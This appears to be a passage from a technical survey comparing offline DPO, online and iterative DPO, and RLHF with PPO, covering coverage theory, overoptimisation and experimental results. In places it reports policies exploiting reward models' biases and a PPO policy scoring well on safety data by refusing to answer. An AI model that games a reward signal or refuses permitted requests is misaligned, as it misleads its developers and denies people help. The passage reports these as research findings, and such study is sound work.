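Yan and colleagues tried a gentler change, using a smaller β for the rejected response than for the preferred one. With values of 0.08 and 0.1, for example, the loss pushes the rejected response's log-probability down 80% as hard as it pushes the preferred one's up. This method beat DPO, IPO and SLiC on their mathematics tests. In a poem-writing task, lowering the rejected response's β below 0.08 brought no consistent improvement, which they suggest is because training becomes too much like SFT.

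### When falling probabilities do no harm

Preferred responses can also lose probability because the policy has found something better. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the reference model gives them equal probability, and annotators compare only the first two. If the policy's scores must lie on a straight line, DPO extends the line correctly to the third. With β = 1, the preferred response falls from 33% to 24%, and the best response, which nobody compared, rises to 67%. Song and colleagues make this argument with a similar example. (As printed, it gives the unseen response the lowest reward, but it works once the two reward weights are swapped.)

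They also ran a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 shared features, in which the best response never appeared in the data. Both DPO and online RL made the best response more likely, while the preferred responses became less likely. In a second simulation, responses shared no features, and DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality. Plain gradient steps cannot raise that average when each response has its own score and all responses start out equally likely, so the second result probably depends on the optimiser or how the policy was set up.

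SFT gives another reason to expect the probability of preferred responses to fall. If SFT on those responses has made the reference model match their distribution, the average log-ratio of policy to reference on them equals −KL(π_ref‖π). This is never positive, so any change to the policy lowers their average log-probability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that summary quality improved at first as the preferred responses became less likely, and declined only after their probability had fallen further. Developers therefore need to check the policy's outputs, because a falling probability alone does not show whether training has gone wrong.

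### How much the data must cover

Whether a policy extends the data correctly depends partly on which responses the data include. Song and colleagues define two versions of coverage, for preference pairs drawn from the reference model. Global coverage means that some constant C satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every policy, prompt and response. Since a policy could always give the same response, the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. Local coverage requires the same only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If ε is the mean squared error of the learned rewards on the reference model's responses, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

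$$\text{DPO: } C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\qquad\qquad \text{RLHF: } C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

Offline methods like DPO therefore need data that cover all responses, while online RL with a KL penalty needs data that cover only the responses that policies near the reference model would give. Song and colleagues also prove that DPO requires global coverage. Without it, some policy fits the rewards accurately on the data but has an infinite KL divergence from the reference model. IPO has the same problem.

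For language models, the difference is one of degree. Every response has some probability, so global coverage holds formally, but with an enormous constant C. A 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so C is at least 10⁶⁰. The local constant can also be very large. Song and colleagues show that RLHF's drift is at most 2R/β, where the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. That limit is 20 nats if R is 1 and β is 0.1, and a policy that far away could put half its probability on a response that the reference model produces once in 10¹⁸ samples. The theory explains why RLHF should be safer when data are sparse, but it does not predict how much safer.

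The proof also assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded, but does not assume this of DPO's implied rewards. Song and colleagues justify this difference by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. A DPO policy kept within the same KL divergence would have the same guarantee, which suggests keeping the DPO loss and adding a KL penalty measured on responses the policy generates during training. These responses need no labels. The method is called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), and is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' method of the same abbreviation in section 6.

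On summarisation, the added penalty reduced drift and improved quality. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, KL divergence fell from 69 nats under DPO to 49, and the win rate against reference summaries rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 nats and the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. These are averages over three seeds. The method still did worse than PPO, so the missing penalty explains only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

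### A penalty that grows faster

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak. The penalty averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, so a response that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes only 6.9. They add a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself, so the same response contributes 1,000. The average ratio also limits how much larger a reward model's error can be on the policy's responses than on the reference model's, so penalising it discourages the policy from favouring responses whose reward is uncertain.

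The resulting method, χPO, changes one expression in the DPO loss. Where DPO has log(π/π_ref), χPO has

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model does. With the new penalty, the limit is roughly 11 times.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an example that has four possible responses. When the dataset has ten comparisons, the reference model gives a safe answer 50% of the time, each of two rare answers 5% of the time, and a bad answer the other 40%. The safe answer has a reward of 0.5 and the bad one 0. One rare answer has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner is not told which. There is a 12% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the learner may then favour the wrong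 one. The table shows the results if it favours the wrong one.

| | Safe answer | Wrongly favoured answer | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| DPO, β = 0.55 (about the best value) | 62% | 15% | 0.34 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

DPO works here with a well-chosen β, but Huang and colleagues prove that in a harder version no value of β lets DPO match χPO as the dataset grows. Adding an SFT loss does not help in the four-response case, because the reference model gives both rare answers equally often and the SFT loss is therefore the same whichever one the learner favours. Earlier guarantees for DPO with an SFT loss relied on a convexity condition that language models do not meet.

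χPO's own guarantee compares it with any policy of interest. The shortfall shrinks roughly like √(c/n), where n is the number of comparisons and c is the average of π/π_ref under that one policy. In the example, c is 2 for always giving the safe answer and 20 for always giving a particular rare one. Competing with the second policy therefore takes about ten times as much data, but its poor coverage does not spoil the comparison with the first.

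The proof assumes a limit on the implied reward gap between any two responses, including those outside the data. This assumption matters because χPO's loss still contains only recorded pairs, and Xu and colleagues' policy, with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9, minimises it too. Huang and colleagues clip the reward gaps in the loss, but only for recorded pairs. Changing the penalty therefore helps when the policy has to extrapolate from a limited set of reward functions, but does not by itself control the probability of responses outside the recorded pairs.

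### Getting worse within one pass through the data

Missing coverage can produce overoptimisation even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested this on summarisation with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences.

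Quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, the same pattern Gao and colleagues had found for RL. With a weak penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter models were usually at their best after training on a quarter of the data and got worse as they drifted further. Each pair had appeared at most once by then, so repeated training on the same examples cannot have caused the decline. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and declined almost immediately. Models trained with IPO drifted less than those trained with the other methods at the same penalty strength β, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

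Gao and colleagues' formula from section 4 fitted the results with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well as their formula, so the results are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied rewards predicted which DPO model would write the best summaries. The decline remained after correcting for response length, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long answers.

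Another way to control drift is to limit each update, as PPO does. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (P²O) multiplies each implied reward by the response's current probability divided by its probability at a recent snapshot of the policy. It clips this ratio to within 15% of 1 and adds a KL penalty towards the reference model. The method generates no responses, so it can measure the ratio and the KL penalty only on text in the dataset.

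The paper's bound on KL divergence from the snapshot holds only if the probability ratios stay within the clipping range for every possible response. Clipping on the dataset's responses therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole policy stays close to the snapshot, contrary to the paper's claim. For example, a snapshot might give three responses probabilities of almost 0.5, almost 0.5 and one in a million, with only the first two in the dataset. An update to 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14 changes the first two by only 14%, which is within the clipping range. But the KL divergence is about 1.5 nats, compared with the claimed limit of about 0.03.

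The experiments used 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs from each of three datasets, with models of up to 1 billion parameters. On a dialogue dataset with the smallest model, drift per token was 0.871 for P²O, 1.125 for DPO, 0.865 for IPO and 0.409 for a variant with an adjustable baseline. P²O ranked 54.7% of test pairs correctly and DPO 56.0%, a negligible difference with so few pairs. According to the paper, its two methods consistently take the top two places across models and datasets, but in one of its tests P²O scored 63% and DPO 77%.

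Removing the clipping raised P²O's drift to about 61, far above ordinary DPO's, so the clipping mainly controls an instability that P²O's own probability ratios introduce. Taking five gradient steps on each batch instead of three also pushed drift above 60, even with clipping. P²O reduced drift modestly in one small setting, and only with carefully chosen values. The reported quality measures all cover how well the model ranks existing responses, so they don't show whether the lower drift improved what the model writes.

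## Experiments that compare the two on the same data

Theory suggests that DPO needs better data coverage than RLHF, but it doesn't predict which method will produce the better language model. Several teams have compared the two in experiments, and their results depend a good deal on which factors they held constant.

In a fair test, both methods use the same human comparisons. If RL's reward instead comes from a program that checks answers, RL has information that DPO lacks. Both methods should also start from the same model, and it needs to suit both, because DPO learns poorly when the starting model would rarely generate responses like those in the dataset.

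Tuning effort is harder to equalise, because PPO has many more settings than DPO. The amount of training is also hard to match, because RL has to generate text and so uses more computing time per update. Giving DPO the same computing time would mean extra passes through the data, which often make the model worse. Some researchers therefore compare the methods at equal KL divergence from the starting model. This shows how much quality each method gains for a given amount of drift, but it ignores differences in computing time. The judge should not share the reward model's errors, or RL will score well by exploiting them.

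### Dialogue and safety

Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with DPO and with PPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of 170,000 comparisons between assistant responses. A separate reward model, which neither method had used in training, scored the SFT model 0.532, the DPO model 0.611 and the PPO model 0.718. GPT-4 compared the DPO and PPO models' answers to 100 prompts and preferred PPO's on 42 and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. If the two models were equally good, a margin at least that wide among the 72 decided prompts would occur about one time in five. Human judges preferred PPO by 45% to 29%, though they agreed with GPT-4 only 60% of the time. PPO did better in all three evaluations, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

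PPO and DPO received slightly unequal training. PPO ran for five passes through the prompts, and the researchers kept the checkpoint that scored highest on validation data. DPO ran for two passes, and the researchers used the best result from several batch sizes.

The safety experiments used SafeRLHF, in which each pair of responses has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues combined these into one preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They started from a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. An evaluation model classified 41.6% of the starting model's responses as safe. DPO raised this to 55.4% and PPO to 99.5%.

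They suspected that DPO did poorly because the Alpaca model wrote text unlike the SafeRLHF responses. After they fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe responses, DPO reached 71.8%, still about 28 points below PPO's 99.6%. Some of DPO's gain may come from imitating safe responses rather than from a closer match between model and data.

The choice of preference pairs mattered as much as the starting model. The table shows the results after Xu and colleagues removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and then after they also removed pairs in which both were safe. Helpfulness is measured relative to a model that the dataset's creators released.

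| Pairs used | DPO: safe | DPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe | PPO: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Without unsafe–unsafe pairs | 80.8% | 2.46 | 92.6% | 5.88 |
| Also without safe–safe pairs | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |

On the smallest set, DPO was as safe as PPO and considerably more helpful. Every remaining pair contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one, so the reward model learned only about safety, and PPO could always do well by refusing to answer. The comparison is flawed because the unfiltered PPO run in the table started from the Alpaca model and the DPO run started from the safer model. Still, PPO's large advantage on the full dataset doesn't carry over to every subset.

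In their main benchmark, Xu and colleagues compare DPO's 95.8% with PPO's 99.5%. Each figure comes from the data on which that method was safest, so the two figures come from different data.

### Programming

The widest gap comes from CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem, and the researchers submitted up to ten that passed the public tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and DPO lowered it to zero. After one pass through the data, the DPO model was writing meaningless fragments of code.

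This collapse of DPO, the single-stage method, is as clear as any reported for PPO. DPO had trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. Likelihood displacement (section 7) is a plausible cause, since two programs for the same problem can have much in common, but Xu and colleagues did not test for it.

The result is less informative about RLHF because PPO's reward came from running the policy's own programs against real tests, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. DPO learned from a fixed collection of other people's programs. PPO also trained for 16 passes and used validation to choose the best checkpoint.

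Xu and colleagues' experiments on APPS (section 2) compare the two methods on more equal terms. The model being trained wrote five programs per problem, the same tests labelled them, and DPO learned from the resulting pairs. The table gives the share of introductory problems that at least one of five attempts solved.

| Code Llama model | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
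| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO beat DPO at every model size, but at 7 billion parameters neither method improved on SFT. DPO still trained on some programs the model had not written, because the researchers supplied a correct one from the dataset whenever all five of the model's attempts failed.

The starting model made a large difference here too. Across all APPS problems, the 13-billion-parameter model solved 12.8% with DPO and 15.1% with PPO when both started from the SFT model. When both started from the pretrained model, DPO solved 0.2% and PPO 13.8%. PPO trains on the model's own outputs, so its performance drops little when the starting model's outputs differ from those in the dataset.

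### One loss, two sources of responses

Comparing PPO with DPO changes both the loss and the source of the responses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) separated these effects by using the IPO loss throughout. The offline policies were trained on a fixed set of response pairs, while the online policies generated new pairs during training, and a preference model trained on the same fixed set labeled the preferred response in each new pair.

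The experiments used four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. An 11-billion-parameter model, in place of people, relabelled all the pairs and judged the results. The policies and the preference model had 770 million parameters each.

On all four datasets, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model, in both online and offline training. Online training generally gave better responses at the same KL divergence, and its best policy beat the best offline policy on every dataset. The lead was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Tuning cannot explain the lead, because the researchers tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and run lengths for offline training but used only one configuration for online training.

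The online policies did have an advantage, because the labels were easy for the preference model to learn. They came from a larger model of the same family and had none of the disagreement found among people. With human labels, the preference model's mistakes could harm online training more.

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better simply because it covers a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, with its label, and used them as a fixed dataset to train a new policy. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, since the new policy starts from the same model and takes the same steps. When the order was random, the policy trained on the same data but did little better than ordinary offline training on most datasets. It came close to the online result only on the Chatbot Arena data. Therefore, neither better coverage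 nor having a preference model label the data explains most of the gap.

In an online run, the policy trains on pairs of responses it is currently likely to give, so an update changes what it writes. After shuffling, many pairs contain responses that the policy is not yet likely to give, or is no longer likely to give. Correcting the ratio between the probabilities of two such responses can lower the loss without much effect on the output. Light shuffling did no harm, and quality fell only when the shuffling was heavier, so the data need not match the current policy exactly. Semi-online training, which refreshes the data only from time to time, could therefore still work.

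### Better data, better classifiers and bigger models

Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training did worse because the original responses were too poor. They replaced both responses in each pair with text from a policy that had finished online training, and the large model labelled the new pairs. The offline policy improved only slightly on the SFT model and stayed far below the policy that had written its data. A larger difference in quality between the paired responses did not help by itself. Results were better when at least one response came from the SFT model, where training starts.

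Tang and colleagues read this as a failure of the theory, because IPO's optimum should improve on the policy that wrote the data. But IPO's objective rewards beating that policy while penalising distance from the SFT model, so the theory allows the optimum to fall short of a much stronger data source. Either way, good responses are of limited use to offline training if the starting model would hardly ever write them.

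Researchers tested 14 preference datasets on one strong SFT model. PPO outperformed DPO across varied datasets, but the choice of data also mattered. Correct preferences between responses mattered more than the quality of the responses.

By the accuracy measure from section 6, offline policies were better than online policies at telling good responses from bad, so a lack of this ability does not seem to explain why they lose. Offline policies were right on 60% to 70% of the original pairs, while online policies, which wrote better responses, did no better than chance. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little relation to response quality.

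The choice of loss mattered more than Tang and colleagues had expected. They repeated the comparison with a simpler loss that only imitates the winning response and doesn't push down the losing one. Online training kept its lead except on the Chatbot Arena data, but this time training on shuffled online data did as well as online training. Coverage therefore seems to explain the gap under this loss but not under IPO. Stale pairs may hurt training mainly through the rejected response, because IPO can keep lowering its probability after the policy has stopped producing it.

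With larger policies, of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed on two of three datasets. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly. Models are now far larger, and the experiment can't show whether the gap eventually closes.

### Why a reward model helps when it adds no information

Tang and colleagues' online policies received new data at every step, but a single refresh can be enough to help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) found this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, where they used DPO to train Pythia models to summarise. The offline runs used the original human comparisons. For the refreshed runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a pair. Both sets of runs used the same SFT model, settings and number of gradient steps. Over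 three seeds, GPT-4o preferred the refreshed policies to the offline ones, even though the researchers had spent considerable time tuning the offline runs. Computing time was not equal, since only the refreshed runs had to generate and score summaries.

The gain is puzzling because the reward model learned from the same human comparisons as offline DPO, so its labels for new summaries add no information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods have the same optimum if the policy and reward model can represent the same rewards, which is similar to the equivalence results in section 6.

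Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the results, so extra samples alone do not explain the difference between the two methods. Weaker control of drift is not a sufficient explanation either, because both kinds of run used the same penalty.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from a limited number of comparisons. Optimising against it then restricts the search to policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO searches among all policies. This extends the result in section 6 that RLHF needs less data when the reward is simpler than the policy. The new claim is that this advantage can remain when the reward model and policy are the same size, because training tends to find simple rules even in large networks.

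Two findings support this. Reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies trained on the same pairs, and a much smaller reward model was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries. Neither finding rules out other causes. For example, a policy's score must be built from the probabilities of individual tokens, while a reward model scores the whole response at once. That restriction could make the policy worse at judging responses, however simple or complex the task is.

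Swamy and colleagues found that the more accurate scorers also picked better summaries. This is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding on classification, because accuracy matters directly when a scorer chooses between responses, but less directly when a policy tested on old pairs has to write its own.

In one setting, where the original pairs came from the SFT model and GPT-4o had labelled them, refreshing the pairs with samples from that same model did only about as well as offline DPO. The fixed data were already on-policy at the start, and their labels came from the model that later judged the results, so a reward model had little to add. Refreshing the pairs with samples from the finished DPO policy did improve the results.

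### Where offline training matches or wins

Several other comparisons do not consistently favour RL. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments (section 5), DPO beat ordinary RL in three of six settings. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) found that the ranking of algorithms changed with model size and the test used.

Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using the same software for every method. SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO are variants of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

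| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – |

SGRPO led DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters but trailed it by 1.5 points at 0.5 billion. Even at the larger size, it led only on the kind of problem used in training. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored within about half a point of one another, and SFT came first. The five models were just as close on three tests of general reasoning.

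The methods trained on different data. SFT used reference solutions, the preference methods used pairs the model generated itself, and RL used fresh responses. So SFT's lead over DPO at 1.5 billion parameters may reflect the value of the reference solutions more than the choice of loss.

Li reports a "complete ranking inversion" at 7 billion parameters, where SimPO went from worst to best. Li did no RL runs at that size, so the inversion is only among offline methods and doesn't show that they overtake RL. Much of the inversion also comes from formatting, because the scores count only answers in the expected format. A more lenient grader lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points to about 80.9% and raises SFT's by 3.9 to about 80.3%, which cuts SimPO's lead from more than nine points to less than one.

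The choice of loss made little difference among preference methods. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each. After correction for multiple comparisons, no alternative was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. The next strongest evidence of a difference was for ORPO, which scored about four points higher than DPO.

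Cost can favour offline training even where RL would do better. *OffSeeker* (2026) argues this for research agents, which have to interact with outside sources during each attempt at a task. An SFT model attempts each task several times, and an evaluator scores the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts at each task with the two worst gives about 21,000 preference pairs, which DPO then uses without further interaction. The dataset is fixed, but the model being trained wrote all of it, and Tang and colleagues found that this kind of offline data worked best.

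### Final quality and stability

Most of these experiments measure the quality of the final model, but the complaint about RLHF in 2023 was that it is unstable. A method could produce better models on average and still fail more often or need more careful tuning.

In experiments by Xu and colleagues, PPO was more sensitive to β than DPO on both dialogue and APPS, which gives some support to the complaint about its settings. On dialogue, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.629, but DPO's only from 0.611 to 0.597. On APPS, changing β moved PPO's score between 13.0% and 15.1%, and DPO's between 12.0% and 12.6%. PPO's worst result still beat DPO's best on both tasks, so PPO was the better choice even with a poorly chosen β. This may not hold for batch size, since small batches badly damaged the PPO model on APPS, as section 2 described.

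When Tang and colleagues tried to reproduce an online run from its saved data, missing one or two batches was enough to make the learning curves diverge drastically. When the replay used identical data, its loss stayed within about 0.1% of the original for most of the run, and the final policies were similar in quality. The replay was offline training, so this sensitivity is not limited to training on freshly generated responses.

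Li measured variation between seeds most directly. At 1.5 billion parameters, three SGRPO runs had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, compared with 0.61 for DPO and about 1.8 for SimPO. RL was therefore no less repeatable than DPO in this setup, but three runs are too few to say much more. If scores are normally distributed, a measured deviation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 3.8. A separate set of five DPO runs at the same size had a deviation of 2.27.

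Li nearly missed this variation. Because of a bug in how the software passed on the random seed, supervised and preference-training runs that should have differed were identical, so some of the original results showed a standard deviation of zero. Li warns that other studies using the same PyTorch component may have the same bug, which would make their methods look more stable than they are.

Both kinds of method sometimes failed outright. DPO collapsed on CodeContests, and Li's models solved almost no problems after CISPO training. CISPO failed at both model sizes, while SGRPO trained well on the same problems in the same software, so the cause is probably the CISPO loss or its implementation rather than an unlucky seed.

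## Preference training on fresh samples

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the fixed dataset with new responses from the current policy. Comparing it with offline DPO and RL helps show how much of a method's performance comes from its algorithm and how much from its data.

### One round of training

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A reward model scores several of the current policy's responses to each prompt. A gradient step on the DPO loss for the highest- and lowest-scoring responses then updates the policy, which generates the next batch. A person, another language model or a program that checks answers can replace the reward model. Developers choose whether to keep the starting model as the reference or periodically replace it with the current policy.

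In iterative DPO, the policy generates responses to a whole set of prompts and trains on all the resulting preference pairs before generating new responses. Semi-online DPO generates new responses more often, but not at every update.

| | RLHF with PPO | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| New responses during training | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge or reward model during training | Yes | No | Yes |
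| Data that change with the policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Value model | Yes | No | No |
| Clipped probability ratio | Yes | No | No |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that online DPO has no distribution shift, which is true of the policy because it trains on its own text. But a reward model fitted to old comparisons still has to score new responses (section 5). Sampling during training also brings back the mismatch between inference and training engines (section 3).

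Fresh samples address the problem of responses that nobody compared. In section 7's example, a policy can give three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 without any increase in the DPO loss, because the third response is missing from the data. If that policy samples its own pairs, 18% of them contain both the first response and the third. If the judge prefers the first, training on those pairs will lower the third's probability.

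Section 6's problem with unanimous labels remains, because a reward model or checking program ranks a given pair of responses the same way every time.

Developers tried iterative training soon after DPO appeared. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports that several groups in 2023 and 2024 collected new preference pairs after each round and got much better results than with offline DPO. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the model judged its own responses, while *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* used problems with checkable answers. Guo and colleagues trained fully online in 2024, using preference labels from another AI model.

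### How often to refresh the samples

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of updates between refreshes. Training started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which also wrote the responses in the offline pairs. A program checked answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored responses to chat prompts. The paper also includes GRPO runs with fresh samples at every update.

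The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems, and results on two chat benchmarks judged by a language model. The AlpacaEval figures are length-adjusted win rates.

| Method | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
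| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing at every update. Online DPO and GRPO were about equal on mathematics, and each led on one chat benchmark. Offline DPO trailed both on every test, so fresh samples mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. The published error margins for mathematics measure variation across repeated tests, not across repeated training runs.

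The chat experiments isolate the effect of fresh samples better than the mathematics experiments, because every DPO run on chat used the same fixed reference model and the same settings. On mathematics, the semi-online and online DPO runs also updated the reference model, while the offline run kept it fixed.

Online DPO also had convergence problems, although it has no value model or clipping. Lanchantin and colleagues report "frequent instabilities" in which training suddenly diverged. They reduced these by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus epsilon, so if epsilon is too small, tiny, noisy gradients can produce full-sized steps.

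On mathematics, keeping the reference model fixed made response length more likely to collapse. Short responses were more often correct early in training, and in the collapsed run the policy learned to write excessively short ones. On chat, refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable to use, since 32 updates covered all the prompts. Chat responses also tended to grow longer, because the reward model scored longer responses higher.

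The policy's next-token predictions became much less varied in every mathematics run with fresh samples, whether it used DPO or GRPO. An entropy bonus did not reliably prevent this. The offline run showed no such change, but the researchers measured variety on the stored responses, so they could have missed a decline.

Fresh samples seemed to limit likelihood displacement. The preferred responses lost little probability during training, and adding an SFT loss, the usual remedy, did not help.

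### Where the improvement comes from

These results suggest that DPO improves because its data stay close to the policy, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that shuffling the data from an online run removes most of its advantage. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, offer a theoretical explanation. The starting policy rarely produces the responses that the best policy would produce, so its first batch of comparisons is not very informative. But if the batch is large enough to improve the policy, the next batch will contain more of those responses.

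Their analysis covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalisation, and a judge whose labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Let C measure how poorly the starting policy covers the best one, R the size of the parameter space and ε the allowed error. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the number of comparisons needed is

$$\text{offline: }\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\qquad\text{on-policy: }\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

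If C is 10,000, R is 10 and ε is 0.1, offline training needs about a million comparisons and on-policy training about 46,000. On-policy training still needs roughly C comparisons in the first round, so it takes many comparisons to improve a policy that almost never writes a good response. The policy also converges to the judge's preferences, including any biases.

Iterative DPO usually adds a separate reward model as well as fresh data, so fresh data alone do not explain its gains. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested the reward model's contribution on dialogue. They relabelled the training pairs with a 7-billion-parameter model that served as the true reward, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The average win rate was 63.3% with offline DPO and 72.7% after three rounds of iterative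 DPO.

The paper's own method, DP3O, fits a preference model to the offline pairs and uses its predictions as soft labels for the policy. If the preference model gives one response a 70% chance of winning, a purely soft label sets a finite target reward gap of 0.85. DP3O reached 68.0%, achieving half of iterative DPO's improvement without fresh samples. It took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO and 0.92 for offline DPO.

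Fresh samples can fail to help when the reward model is unsuitable. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, used the same reward model for offline and online DPO. Offline DPO rose to about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and varied much more. *CroCo* attributes this to the policy exploiting the reward model's biases on its own changing output. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it directly.

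The improvements over offline DPO come from fresh responses and a separate judge, both of which RLHF already used, so these experiments give no evidence that dropping RL improves quality. Online DPO does not need the value model that PPO uses, but neither does GRPO, which is an RL method.

### Errors that build up over several rounds

Repeated rounds can also make a policy worse. *TPMM-DPO* tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using each round's policy as the reference for the next. A reward model labelled the new pairs, and the researchers then flipped some labels at random. The table gives the win rate against the SFT model.

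| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

With clean labels the policy kept improving, so the moving reference alone caused no visible harm in three rounds. With noisy labels, a policy that has learned a mistake becomes the next reference, and the DPO loss no longer pulls the policy back from that mistake. The proposed fix is to use a weighted average of all the policies so far as the reference. With 10% of labels flipped, this raised the third-round win rate to 68.4%. The experiment did not include a run with noisy labels and a fixed reference, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from moving the reference.

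Zhang and colleagues found that iterative DPO could tolerate more noise. With 30% of labels flipped, its win rate rose every round and ended at 54.4%, above offline DPO's 49.1%. With 45% flipped, it fell from 19.3% to 11.3% over three rounds, while offline DPO scored 37.6%. The flipped labels were in the preference model's training data, where random errors can partly average out. But if too many labels are wrong, the preference model learns to rank worse responses higher and consistently mislabels the new pairs.

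In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), iterative DPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model amplified persona traits when each round started from the previous round's model. Restarting every round from the initial model stopped the amplification. Restarting also reset the reference model, so the experiment does not separate the effect of changing the starting model from the effect of changing the reference model.

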